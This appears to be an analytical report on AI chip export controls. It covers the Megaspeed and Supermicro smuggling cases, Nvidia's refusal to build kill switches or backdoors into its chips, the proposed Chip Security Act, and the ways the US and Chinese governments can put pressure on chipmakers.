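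The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their account of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

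According to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about server purchases. Alice Huang left Megaspeed at the end of August. In October 2025, after the New York Times reported on the US investigation, Nvidia said its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and found no reason to believe that the company had diverted chips. Nvidia described Megaspeed as running a small commercial cloud.

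This reply is hard to reconcile with the "no sell" list. Nvidia may have stopped sales as a precaution while the government investigated, then honestly reported that its visits had turned up nothing. The visits may also have covered only the sites that Megaspeed wanted Nvidia to see. Either way, Nvidia publicly vouched for Megaspeed four months after it had stopped selling to the company. An independent inspector would have had less reason to comment before the investigation ended.

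BIS took public action against Megaspeed more than a year later. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which bars it from buying American semiconductors (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The department also listed six affiliates over suspected diversion (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). To list a company, the government needs reasonable cause to believe that it threatens national security or foreign policy, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

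The claims about Megaspeed have very different standing.

| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 | The US government confirms it |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Commerce suspects it and the Justice Department is investigating; Megaspeed says its business is lawful |
| 240,000 chips went to China | Press reports allege it |
| Alice Huang made false declarations about server purchases | Singapore's police found insufficient evidence |
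| Alice Huang knowingly gave inaccurate information about her role | Singapore's police gave her a warning for it |
| Nvidia sold to a customer it believed was diverting chips | Jensen Huang denies it |

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports the findings of Singapore's police, who are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. The warning to Alice Huang is the best official evidence of deception, but it concerns her role in the company, not where the chips went.

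Poor information could explain some of Nvidia's behaviour. Nvidia classifies revenue by where the direct customer has its headquarters, and in the July quarter customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China provided only 1.3 percent of the total. If a Singaporean company bought its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, Nvidia's revenue from the chips would be counted under Taiwan. Nvidia estimates how much of its Taiwanese revenue is for American and European users, which suggests that it does not know exactly. But The Straits Times describes Megaspeed as Nvidia's partner in the region, and a company can reasonably ask its partners who owns them and where their machines are.

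The evidence that Nvidia went easy on Megaspeed is mostly about timing. Nvidia cut Megaspeed off about a month after Commerce asked for its records, and at least five months after Commerce began to investigate. If Nvidia had found the problem first through its own checks, it would have good reason to make that public. But Nvidia still acted 17 months before the government put Megaspeed on the Entity List. A chipmaker can evidently move faster than a regulator once it decides to act, which is a reason to give it some part in enforcement.

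Personal ties complicate the case further. Hendrix reports that Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, whom some US authorities suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive on the day that Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed. He testified that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information and did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. The relationship could have influenced his judgement, but it is less likely to have influenced compliance staff if they did not know about it. A conflict of interest like this could arise even at a company with no financial reason to protect the customer, so a comparison of margins and penalties does not account for it.

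Nvidia may also have influenced the investigation. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that Commerce investigators were told to clear contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, after Nvidia's lawyer called him. The department has not said who gave the order. Senior officials sometimes coordinate contact with a large company for ordinary reasons, so the timing does not prove that the call caused the restriction. If the call did cause it, Nvidia could affect the chance of a penalty even without being the official verifier, and moving the checks to BIS would reduce the problem less than the calculation suggests.

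### The $2.5 billion prosecution

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro, one of the main manufacturers of servers that contain Nvidia's chips. One was Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member. The others were a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to act as a front for customers in China, buying about $2.5 billion of servers from 2024 onwards. The prosecutors did not charge Supermicro or Nvidia.

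The $2.5 billion is the value of what the Southeast Asian company bought. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If that is right, a large shipment was under way in the same weeks that Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of smuggling.

According to the indictment, the conspirators prepared for inspections by filling storage sites with thousands of dummy servers that looked real but did not work, and by moving labels and serial numbers onto them. This would fool an inspector who only compared the numbers on the racks with a delivery list. But a dummy could not produce a signed attestation, because it has no device key. An inspector who switched on a few servers at random would probably also have discovered the fraud.

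These allegations suggest that Nvidia had poor information and that others were deceptive. Nvidia sold chips to Supermicro, an established American manufacturer, which sold servers to the company that allegedly diverted them. Nvidia might have noticed that a little-known buyer was receiving billions of dollars of its products, but only if Supermicro had told it who the buyer was.

The Supermicro case is closer to the incentive problem. The company had rules against diversion and staff who enforced them. Prosecutors allege that a senior executive, whose job was to increase sales, helped the buyer get around those staff. Supermicro's shares fell sharply after the charges, so the company did not benefit in the end. The people who handle a deal can have stronger reasons to approve it than the company does. A chipmaker that verified its own chips would face the same risk with any employee who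 could change a result or tell a customer when to expect a visit.

### Why the court cases mostly show deception

Other prosecutions follow a similar pattern. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which buyers allegedly used shell companies and false paperwork to get chips into China. In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments counted seventeen defendants in six investigations into alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. In most of these cases, the defendants are accused of lying to suppliers, which supports Nvidia's view that it is a target of smugglers.

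But court records are a biased sample, because prosecutors need a crime and a false document is good evidence of one. A supplier that asks too few questions, or accepts a weak answer from a growing customer, may not have broken any law, so its conduct would seldom appear in an indictment. Smugglers also have less need to forge convincing documents if suppliers rarely check them. A shipment can involve both a dishonest buyer and a lenient seller.

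Sales records would not settle the question either. They can show that chips reached forbidden users, as Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, but not what the chipmaker suspected when it sold the chips.

Nvidia's internal correspondence would be better evidence. It might show whether compliance staff questioned Megaspeed's orders before Commerce asked for the records, how much the company spent checking its customers, and whether a manager ever overruled a refusal. The committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, told Huang at the December hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related documents. If the documents show that staff raised no concerns about a company that had grown from nothing to billions of dollars of orders, investigators will still have to determine whether staff missed the signs or had learned not to report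 them.

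## Why does Nvidia reject kill switches and backdoors, and how far does the objection reach?

Nvidia has promised never to build kill switches or backdoors into its chips, so it might refuse to license its chips even if a government asked. David Reber, its chief security officer, made this promise in August 2025 in the company's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. China's internet regulator had just summoned Nvidia over the H20, the chip it designed for the Chinese market. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the regulator claimed that someone could disable the H20 remotely and track its location, but no public evidence supported this. In the magazine's view, Reber was writing at least as much for American lawmakers, who were considering the Chip Security Act, as for China.

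Reber's objection applies fully to remote disabling and hidden access. It applies partly to expiring licences, and hardly at all to the checks Nvidia now runs.

### Reber's argument

Reber argues that because Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, as well as AI data centres, a control that could stop them could do great harm in the wrong hands. Reber calls such a control a single point of failure. Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one mistake does not bring down a whole system, but a kill switch would let whoever reached it get past every layer at once. Reber also expects attackers to reach it. A backdoor that a government meant only for its own officials would work just as well for a thief with the same key.

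Reber also objects that a hard-wired kill switch would be permanent, because a company can update software but cannot rewire chips it has already sold. Yet Spectre and Meltdown, which Reber cites as an example, were flaws in the hardware of processors from Intel and other companies, and after researchers disclosed them in 2018, the industry reduced the danger with software and firmware updates that somewhat slowed the processors. The objection applies best to features that no update can change, such as the public key that Petrie's hardware design would build into a chip's circuits.

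Reber also warns that customers would stop trusting American technology. He compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. The buyer would object even if the dealer never used it. More than a third of Nvidia's revenue comes from customers based outside the United States, so it has a commercial reason to make this argument, but the argument could still be right.

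His history is less reliable. Reber writes that until recently everybody agreed that companies should fix vulnerabilities and not create them, but a 1994 US law requires phone companies to build networks that the police can tap with a court order. The phone companies' later experience does support his warning. In 2024, US agencies reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of them and copied some of the information that the police had requested under court orders.

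### The Clipper chip

Reber's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies each held half of it. The chip sent an extra block of data with every call. Officials who had both halves of the chip's key could use that block to recover the key to the call. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the data, and refused to decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong.

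In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could defeat this. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could generate random blocks until one passed. Users could then have strongly encrypted conversations that the government could not decrypt. Few manufacturers had adopted the chip, which was voluntary and cost about $16 to $26. CPO Magazine reports that the government abandoned it in 1996.

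Reber cites the Clipper chip as proof that backdoors help hostile actors. But the flaw that Blaze found let users escape the government's control rather than letting outsiders listen in. It is therefore better evidence that unwilling owners can defeat a control than that attackers will take it over. A smuggler might get past a licence check in a similar way. The Clipper chip also suggests that threshold signing may not win customers' trust, because splitting each key between two agencies did not satisfy the chip's critics.

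Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers, fits Reber's warning better. Whoever chose one of its constants could predict the numbers it produced and break encryption that relied on them. According to CPO Magazine, the security company RSA accepted $10 million from the NSA to include Dual EC in some of its products. In 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks disclosed that intruders had altered the code in its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's Dual EC constant with their own, which would have let them read customers' protected traffic.

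The Clipper chip and Dual EC both gave outsiders a way to read encrypted messages. A chip's attestation or location report gives nobody access to the owner's data, so both cases are weak arguments against such reports.

### Testing the objection function by function

"Verifying and licensing" could involve several functions, and they differ greatly in the harm an attacker could do with them.

| Function | What an attacker could do with it | Does Reber's objection apply? |
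|---|---|---|
| Identity attestation | Fake a chip's reports | No |
| Location reports | Fake a chip's location or learn roughly where it is | Mostly no |
| Expiring licences | Unlock smuggled chips, or stop chips slowly by blocking renewals | Partly |
| Remote disabling | Stop every connected chip at once | Yes |
| Hidden access | Read or change the owner's data unnoticed | Yes |

Nvidia sells attestation as a security feature, so it can hardly regard attestation as a backdoor. Attestation relies on a device key in the chip's fuses that the owner cannot change, so Reber cannot be objecting to every fixed function in hardware. Someone who extracted the key could impersonate the chip but could not use the key to stop the chip.

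Reber does not mention location checks, so the dispute over whether they are backdoors is mostly among others. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that timing-based checks are not backdoors, because the software would be documented and under the owner's control. It also argues that they are not kill switches, because they could not slow or stop a chip, and not spyware, because they would reveal only the chip's location, to within about 50 miles, and nothing about its work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandate could make chips less secure.

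The Action Fund is right that location software the owner knowingly installs is not a backdoor. It could still make a server less secure, because any program that answers outside messages gives attackers something else to probe. The Action Fund replies that the location checks would use the same authenticated channels as attestation. That would keep the extra risk small, provided the chipmaker wrote the software carefully and let outsiders test it.

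A location check would become a kill switch if the chipmaker added geofencing, which makes a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. Nvidia's objection would then apply in full, because a mistaken location could stop an honest owner's chips, and an attacker who could fake the location could stop them deliberately.

Expiring licences are the hardest function to classify. Nobody sends the chip a command to stop, and the buyer knows about the licence from the start, so Reber's complaint about controls that work without the owner's knowledge and consent does not apply. But the key holder could still stop a chip by declining to renew its licence, which to the owner would be a slow kill switch. In Reber's car comparison, the dealer would have no remote control, but the car would need a new code from the dealer every month, and many drivers would dislike that almost as much.

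But hackers could do less damage with licences than with a true kill switch. Someone who stole the licence key could unlock chips, but to stop them, an attacker would have to keep the licensing service down until their existing licences ran out. If the 10,000-chip cluster used 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, a three-day outage would stop about 1,000 chips. A stolen kill-switch command could stop all 10,000 within minutes if they were online.

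Threshold signing would address part of the objection, because no single theft or outage could compromise the licence key. The customer would still need other people's permission to use a machine it had bought, which is the point of Reber's comparison. Nvidia sells licences for its virtual GPU software, so it does not object to all licences, but a customer without one of these can still use the chip itself.

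Reber condemns hidden access more plainly than any other function, and its absence is also what Nvidia would find hardest to prove. He recommends independent validation of products, but outsiders cannot read Nvidia's encrypted firmware. By Reber's standard, the key that signs this firmware is also a single point of failure.

### When an optional tool becomes a condition of purchase

Some people had suggested modeling AI chip controls on phone features such as "find my phone." Reber rejected the comparison because those features are optional software that the user controls. He approved of monitoring software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence met that description when Nvidia launched it as an opt-in service, but Nvidia now requires it for neoclouds outside the United States.

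Fleet Intelligence still meets most of Reber's conditions. It is software, customers know about it, and they can delete it and keep using their chips. But a neocloud that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips cannot easily refuse it. Similarly, few people would call location tracking on a work phone optional just because the employee knows about it and could resign. Fleet Intelligence also differs from "find my phone" in that it sends data to the company that sold the chips as well as to their owner.

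For these neoclouds, the tool is no longer optional in Reber's sense, although it is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Nvidia moved from praising optional tools to requiring one in about 15 months, and a cautious customer might wonder which condition it will drop next. The most important condition is that chips keep running without the software. If Nvidia changed its driver to work only while the monitoring program was running, it would create a kill switch without changing the hardware.

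### What the Chip Security Act rules out

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware. The Action Fund also quotes Nvidia's view that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". But it leaves out the first word of Reber's phrase, "optional", which would no longer be true if the law required those features.

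The latest public wording of the Act does not oblige the Secretary of Commerce to require kill switches, but it does not forbid the Secretary from doing so. The wording comes from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. Under its interpretation clause, nobody may read the Act as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A similar disclaimer covers location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware.

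Another part of Huizenga's text gives the Secretary some room to go further. Within two years, the Secretary would have to assess possible improvements to the first set of mechanisms, and could then make them compulsory. The assessment could cover any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which might include a licence check, but it would have to consider whether each method would slow chips down or introduce new vulnerabilities. A court might read the disclaimer as a sign that Congress did not want kill switches, but a sentence beginning "the Secretary may not require" would leave much less room for dispute.

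The Action Fund also says location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. Huizenga's text would let the Secretary keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require chipmakers to supply the information. That would not be spyware, because the law would be public, but the government could collect far more than the Action Fund suggests.

In other respects the text addresses Reber's objection well. It covers only chips for AI data centres outside the United States, so the game consoles and most of the medical equipment on his list would be exempt. Companies could also comply through inspections, which need no new function in the chip.

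Reber had more reason for concern in August 2025, when the bill would have had the Commerce Department assess whether chips also needed mechanisms that could degrade their performance or disable them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Before the bill was introduced, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to prevent chips without a proper licence from starting up. The wording may change again, because Congress had yet to release the final defence bill as of December 4, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

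### What the industry says in public and in private

The chip industry also opposes location checks on practical grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), to which Nvidia and AMD belong, came out against the Chip Security Act on March 3. Its president, John Neuffer, called the mechanisms the bill would put on chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Like Reber, Neuffer warned of a loss of global trust in American chips.

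Later that month, a House committee approved a version that allowed other methods. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits and "legal attestations" as alternatives to location trackers. A legal attestation is a company's formal statement about its chips, not a report signed by a chip. If on-chip checks proved infeasible, the Commerce Department could choose one of these alternatives.

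Some companies support the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that GeoComply signed a letter supporting it. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in the bill, just as the chipmakers have an interest in avoiding new costs.

Foster's November 2026 account of his private talks with Nvidia, which the company has not confirmed, is very different. He said Nvidia's reaction to technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster co-sponsored the bill, so he has an interest in the matter too. He did not ask Nvidia why it wasn't already using such safeguards voluntarily, though the answer might have shown whether its real objection was technical or commercial.

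The account is still plausible, because Nvidia had a working location tool by December 2025, three months before the association's statement. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", but gives no source. When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly. It replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products, according to Bot Mutiny.

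Foster's account and the association's statement could both be accurate. Nvidia's representatives may have meant that they could add a location check to their own recent chips. The association was speaking for many companies, about a requirement that would have to work worldwide and against smugglers trying to cheat it. The Action Fund says trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it, and objects that nobody can do that while the industry opposes deployment. Nvidia has now begun a large deployment, and publishing the results could help settle whether the technology works at scale.

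### An unwilling key holder

Reber wrote that trustworthy systems do not contain backdoors or kill switches and never will. If Nvidia's chips later needed licences to run, customers who had relied on his statement would have good reason to feel misled. Having a regulator sign the licences would not solve this problem, because Reber's promise concerns what is in the chips, and Nvidia would still have to build in the check that stops an unlicensed chip.

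Congress could require Nvidia to build the check and hold the key, but Nvidia might do the job badly because it objects to it. It could approve every request automatically, spend too little on protecting the key, or lobby each year for longer licences. Each of these would please its customers, and a regulator would struggle to prove that any of them was deliberate. A government that wants licensing would do better to find a key holder that supports it.

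The promise is also valuable as a commitment. A company that cannot stop chips after selling them cannot give in to someone who wants a particular customer's chips stopped. A neocloud that borrows to buy 10,000 chips can assure its lenders that the chips will keep earning money even if the neocloud falls out with Nvidia.

Nvidia has reason to keep its commitment, because it would lose sales and might face lawsuits from customers if it broke it. But it can write new firmware at any time, and customers have limited means of checking what is in it. Nvidia could make the commitment more credible by letting an independent laboratory read the firmware and publish its findings.

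A promise not to stop chips could make Nvidia a better verifier. A foreign neocloud has less to fear from Nvidia's monitoring program if Nvidia cannot switch off the neocloud's chips. If Nvidia also held the licence key, a report of missing chips could lead it to shut down the whole cluster. The neocloud would then have more reason to hide faults, delay its reports, or buy its next chips from another company.

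## How can governments put pressure on a chipmaker that holds these powers?

A chipmaker can promise never to stop a customer's chips, but a government may be able to make it break that promise. Governments can already obtain most of the records that Nvidia holds, and they can restrict its sales. If Nvidia also issued chip licences, governments could press it to refuse them. Forcing Nvidia to write new firmware would be legally harder, at least in the United States, but outsiders might never find out if it happened. The US government has more leverage over Nvidia than any other government, because the company has its headquarters and largest customers in the United States. The Chinese government's main power is to keep Nvidia out of a very large market.

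### Seven ways to apply pressure

The table assumes a chipmaker that issues chip licences, which Nvidia does not do today.

| Channel | Reveal data? | Refuse a chip licence? | Change firmware? | Would outsiders know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Yes | Yes, if the law provides for it | Yes, if the law provides for it | Yes |
| Export-licence conditions | Yes | Yes, as the price of future exports | Yes, as the price of future exports | Often not |
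| Emergency production powers | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Sometimes |
| Secret orders | Yes | Untested | Untested in the US | Only through a leak or a court case |
| Market access | Yes, if the company wants the sales enough | Same | Same | They would see a ban, but perhaps not the terms for lifting it |
| Investigations | Yes | Only indirectly, for example in a settlement | Only indirectly | Often much later |
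| Informal requests | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Only if someone talks |

The US government can tell a company privately that a product now needs an export licence, and BIS can attach conditions to that licence. The government told Nvidia on April 9, 2025 that the H20 needed one, and the public found out six days later, when Nvidia informed its investors. US law generally keeps licence details confidential, so BIS could require daily location records from Nvidia, or particular firmware on every exported chip, without telling Nvidia's customers.

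The main emergency power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, allocate scarce goods, and collect information from companies. The Act clearly covers an order to supply the Pentagon first, but probably not an order to write firmware that stops someone else's chips, because the rules under the Act let a company turn down orders for things it does not normally supply. But officials may read the Act more broadly. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it against the AI developer Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on military use of its models.

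US investigators can get customer records under court orders that forbid the company from telling the customer. They have had less success getting companies to change firmware. In 2016, a federal court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would remove the limit on passcode guesses on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused and published its reasons, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. No higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

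Governments can give a company a secret order, which it can't fight in public. In 2025, the British government ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, under a law that bars companies from revealing such orders. The public learned of it from a leak, and Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British users. A chipmaker that received a similar order could sign special firmware for one customer. This would work only if the customer installed the firmware, but they would have little reason to suspect an update with the maker's genuine signature.

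An investigation can change what a company does before anyone orders it to. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after Commerce asked for its records. Huang told senators that the decision followed visits to Megaspeed's data centres. Mollman reports that Nvidia's staff got the impression during those visits that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. The visits and the request for records could both have contributed.

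Congress has had a similar effect. Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement, which no law obliged it to impose, a day before House members questioned Huang in private. The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted something to show them, though it had been extending the tool for a year.

### The duties in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would put some of this pressure into public law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would have required exported AI chips to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". The text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June instead specifies a result, requiring that the mechanism make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

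The definition that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department a wide choice of what to require. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it covers mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical measures such as periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be.

The committee's version contains two main duties, each with a deadline of one year after the Act becomes law:

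- Commerce must require covered chips to have a security mechanism when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.
- Commerce must issue a rule under which BIS hears whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The rule must cover tampering and attempts to fake a result, and allow reasonable time for checks and repairs.

The reporting duty would let BIS learn of missing chips without waiting for an audit. Commerce would still have to decide how long a chip can be out of contact before that counts as a failure, and a long limit would restore much of Nvidia's discretion.

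Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the deadlines are too long. The original bill allowed 180 days for both duties. Congress also extended the timetable for stronger mechanisms. Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, so a law passed in December 2026 might not produce them until December 2030. The March version says Commerce "may" require suitable mechanisms, where the original said "shall".

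Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an inspection on a predictable date gives a smuggler time to prepare. Random or short-notice visits would be better. The Supermicro prosecution supports this, since the defendants allegedly had time to fill storage sites with dummy servers. The Act would allow Commerce to require surprise visits but would not oblige it to do so.

None of these duties would require a chipmaker to refuse to license a chip. They could lead to new firmware if Commerce chose a mechanism that needed it, but Commerce would have to publish a rule, so outsiders would know.

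### How far the bill has got

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to *Chip Security Act*, a wtfvote.us page that tracks the bill. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips will not reach the Chinese military.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July, senators planned to include it in a package of amendments with two related bills, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a say in chip exports to countries such as China and temporarily ban sales of the most advanced chips there. The other, the MATCH Act,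 would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The technology industry opposed all three bills, and the administration had not publicly stated its view.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) explains that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another, but the two chambers still had to agree on one text. Support grew during the hearings on Nvidia. On November 30, Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called for the defence bill to include technology restrictions (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress had not released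 the final text by December 4, so it could still change or drop the Chip Security Act.

### Pressure through the remote-access rule

BIS issued its November rule on remote access within days of Huang's resignation, and it did not need Congress to do so. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

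The rule pushes chipmakers to find out more about their customers' customers, because whether a chipmaker needs an export licence now depends partly on who a neocloud's tenants are. Morrison Foerster explain that operators must count data centres together if they share work as a single system. The rule also covers later changes in tenants, so a neocloud that bought its chips to serve Malaysian hospitals would need a licence before turning enough of them over to Chinese tenants.

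Data centres that served Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening future shipments because neither it nor Nvidia has a routine way to stop the chips these data centres already have. If Nvidia issued 30-day chip licences, BIS could tell it to stop renewing them for any data centre that missed the deadline, and the whole cluster would stop working by late March. BIS could then enforce an export rule on chips that are already installed, and Nvidia would have to carry it out.

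Nvidia announced on November 30 that it was applying the rule worldwide, and it supports legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis. A statute would be harder to challenge in court and harder for a later administration to withdraw.

### A price for selling to China

The US government has also used export licences to obtain money. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, including the H20. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected this share but had published no regulation requiring it. Lawyers questioned the deal because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for considering licence applications.

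In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 in China if the government received 25 percent. The administration collected this share through an import tariff, which avoided the constitutional problem. The H200s come from Taiwan and must pass through the United States for laboratory testing before going on to China, and the tariff applies when they enter the United States.

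A government that can demand a quarter of the revenue from chip sales could also demand a change to the chip as a condition of allowing those sales. Nvidia could refuse, but it would lose the sales. The H20 terms were informal for months, so a technical demand might never appear in a published rule.

The arrangement gives the government a financial stake too. If Nvidia sells $1 billion of H200s to China at a 70 percent gross margin and pays the whole 25 percent itself, the government collects $250 million of the $700 million gross profit and Nvidia keeps $450 million. Officials suspicious of a buyer would then share some of Nvidia's reasons to give that buyer the benefit of the doubt.

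### The president and the board

Officials can influence a chipmaker without any legal power. Five days after Huang resigned in November 2026, chairman Harvey Jones told investors the company did not intend to bring him back. Trump argued for Huang's return several times over the following days. On November 23, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

Nvidia acknowledged in its announcement that the board had received input from senior levels of the US government, and on that basis it was confident that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. It did not name the officials or describe what they had told the board. The White House's communications director said that Trump was "totally involved" (Mollman, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). The news site Semafor reported that Trump had joined a board meeting by phone, but it relied on one unnamed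 source. Huang testified that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job. He also testified that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The board may have had enough commercial reason to reverse itself. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 percent on the day of the announcement, and the directors said they were satisfied with Huang's candour. Nobody has produced evidence that Trump asked for anything in return. Still, a chief executive who got his job back with the president's help would find it awkward to refuse a private request to delay one customer's licences or speed up another's.

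Chipmakers can also influence governments. At the December hearing, Huang did not dispute that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's new White House ballroom, though he described it as a gift to the country, according to JC Post's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026). A company on good terms with the White House might escape demands that a less favoured rival, perhaps AMD or a start-up, would have to meet. Customers could not tell whether a chipmaker's checks reflected the rules or its standing in Washington.

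Congress can uncover some of these contacts. Senators have discussed subpoenaing Nvidia's directors, and the Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* recommends that lawmakers spell out what the government expects of technology companies whose decisions affect national security. Clear expectations would make an improper request easier to recognise and refuse.

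### China's summons and its guidance to buyers

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip and to submit documents. The US government had agreed that same month to let Nvidia resume selling the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

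Nvidia denied the allegation, saying that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Reber's longer statement followed within days.

Beijing then discouraged purchases, mostly in private, so outsiders know about its guidance from press reports:

- In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.
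- In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.
- In November, Reuters reported that the government had barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money.
- In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs officials had been told not to let the H200 in. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

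The January approvals show that Beijing can quickly go from treating a chip as unwelcome to accepting it. They do not seem to have restored a dependable market, since Nvidia's forecast still includes no revenue from AI chips for data centres in China.

China can also demand information as a condition of doing business. Since 2021, its rules have required suppliers of network products to report security flaws to the government within two days of discovering them. If these rules apply to a chip's firmware, Chinese officials could learn of a flaw before most owners had installed the fix. Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to help the country's intelligence services and to keep that help secret, and Nvidia employs engineers in China.

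### What satisfies Washington can cost sales in Beijing

Beijing summoned Nvidia over the H20 before Congress had voted on the Chip Security Act and before Nvidia had released any location software. The proposal alone gave Beijing a reason to question a chip already on sale. When senators moved to put the Act into the defence bill a year later, Beijing denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

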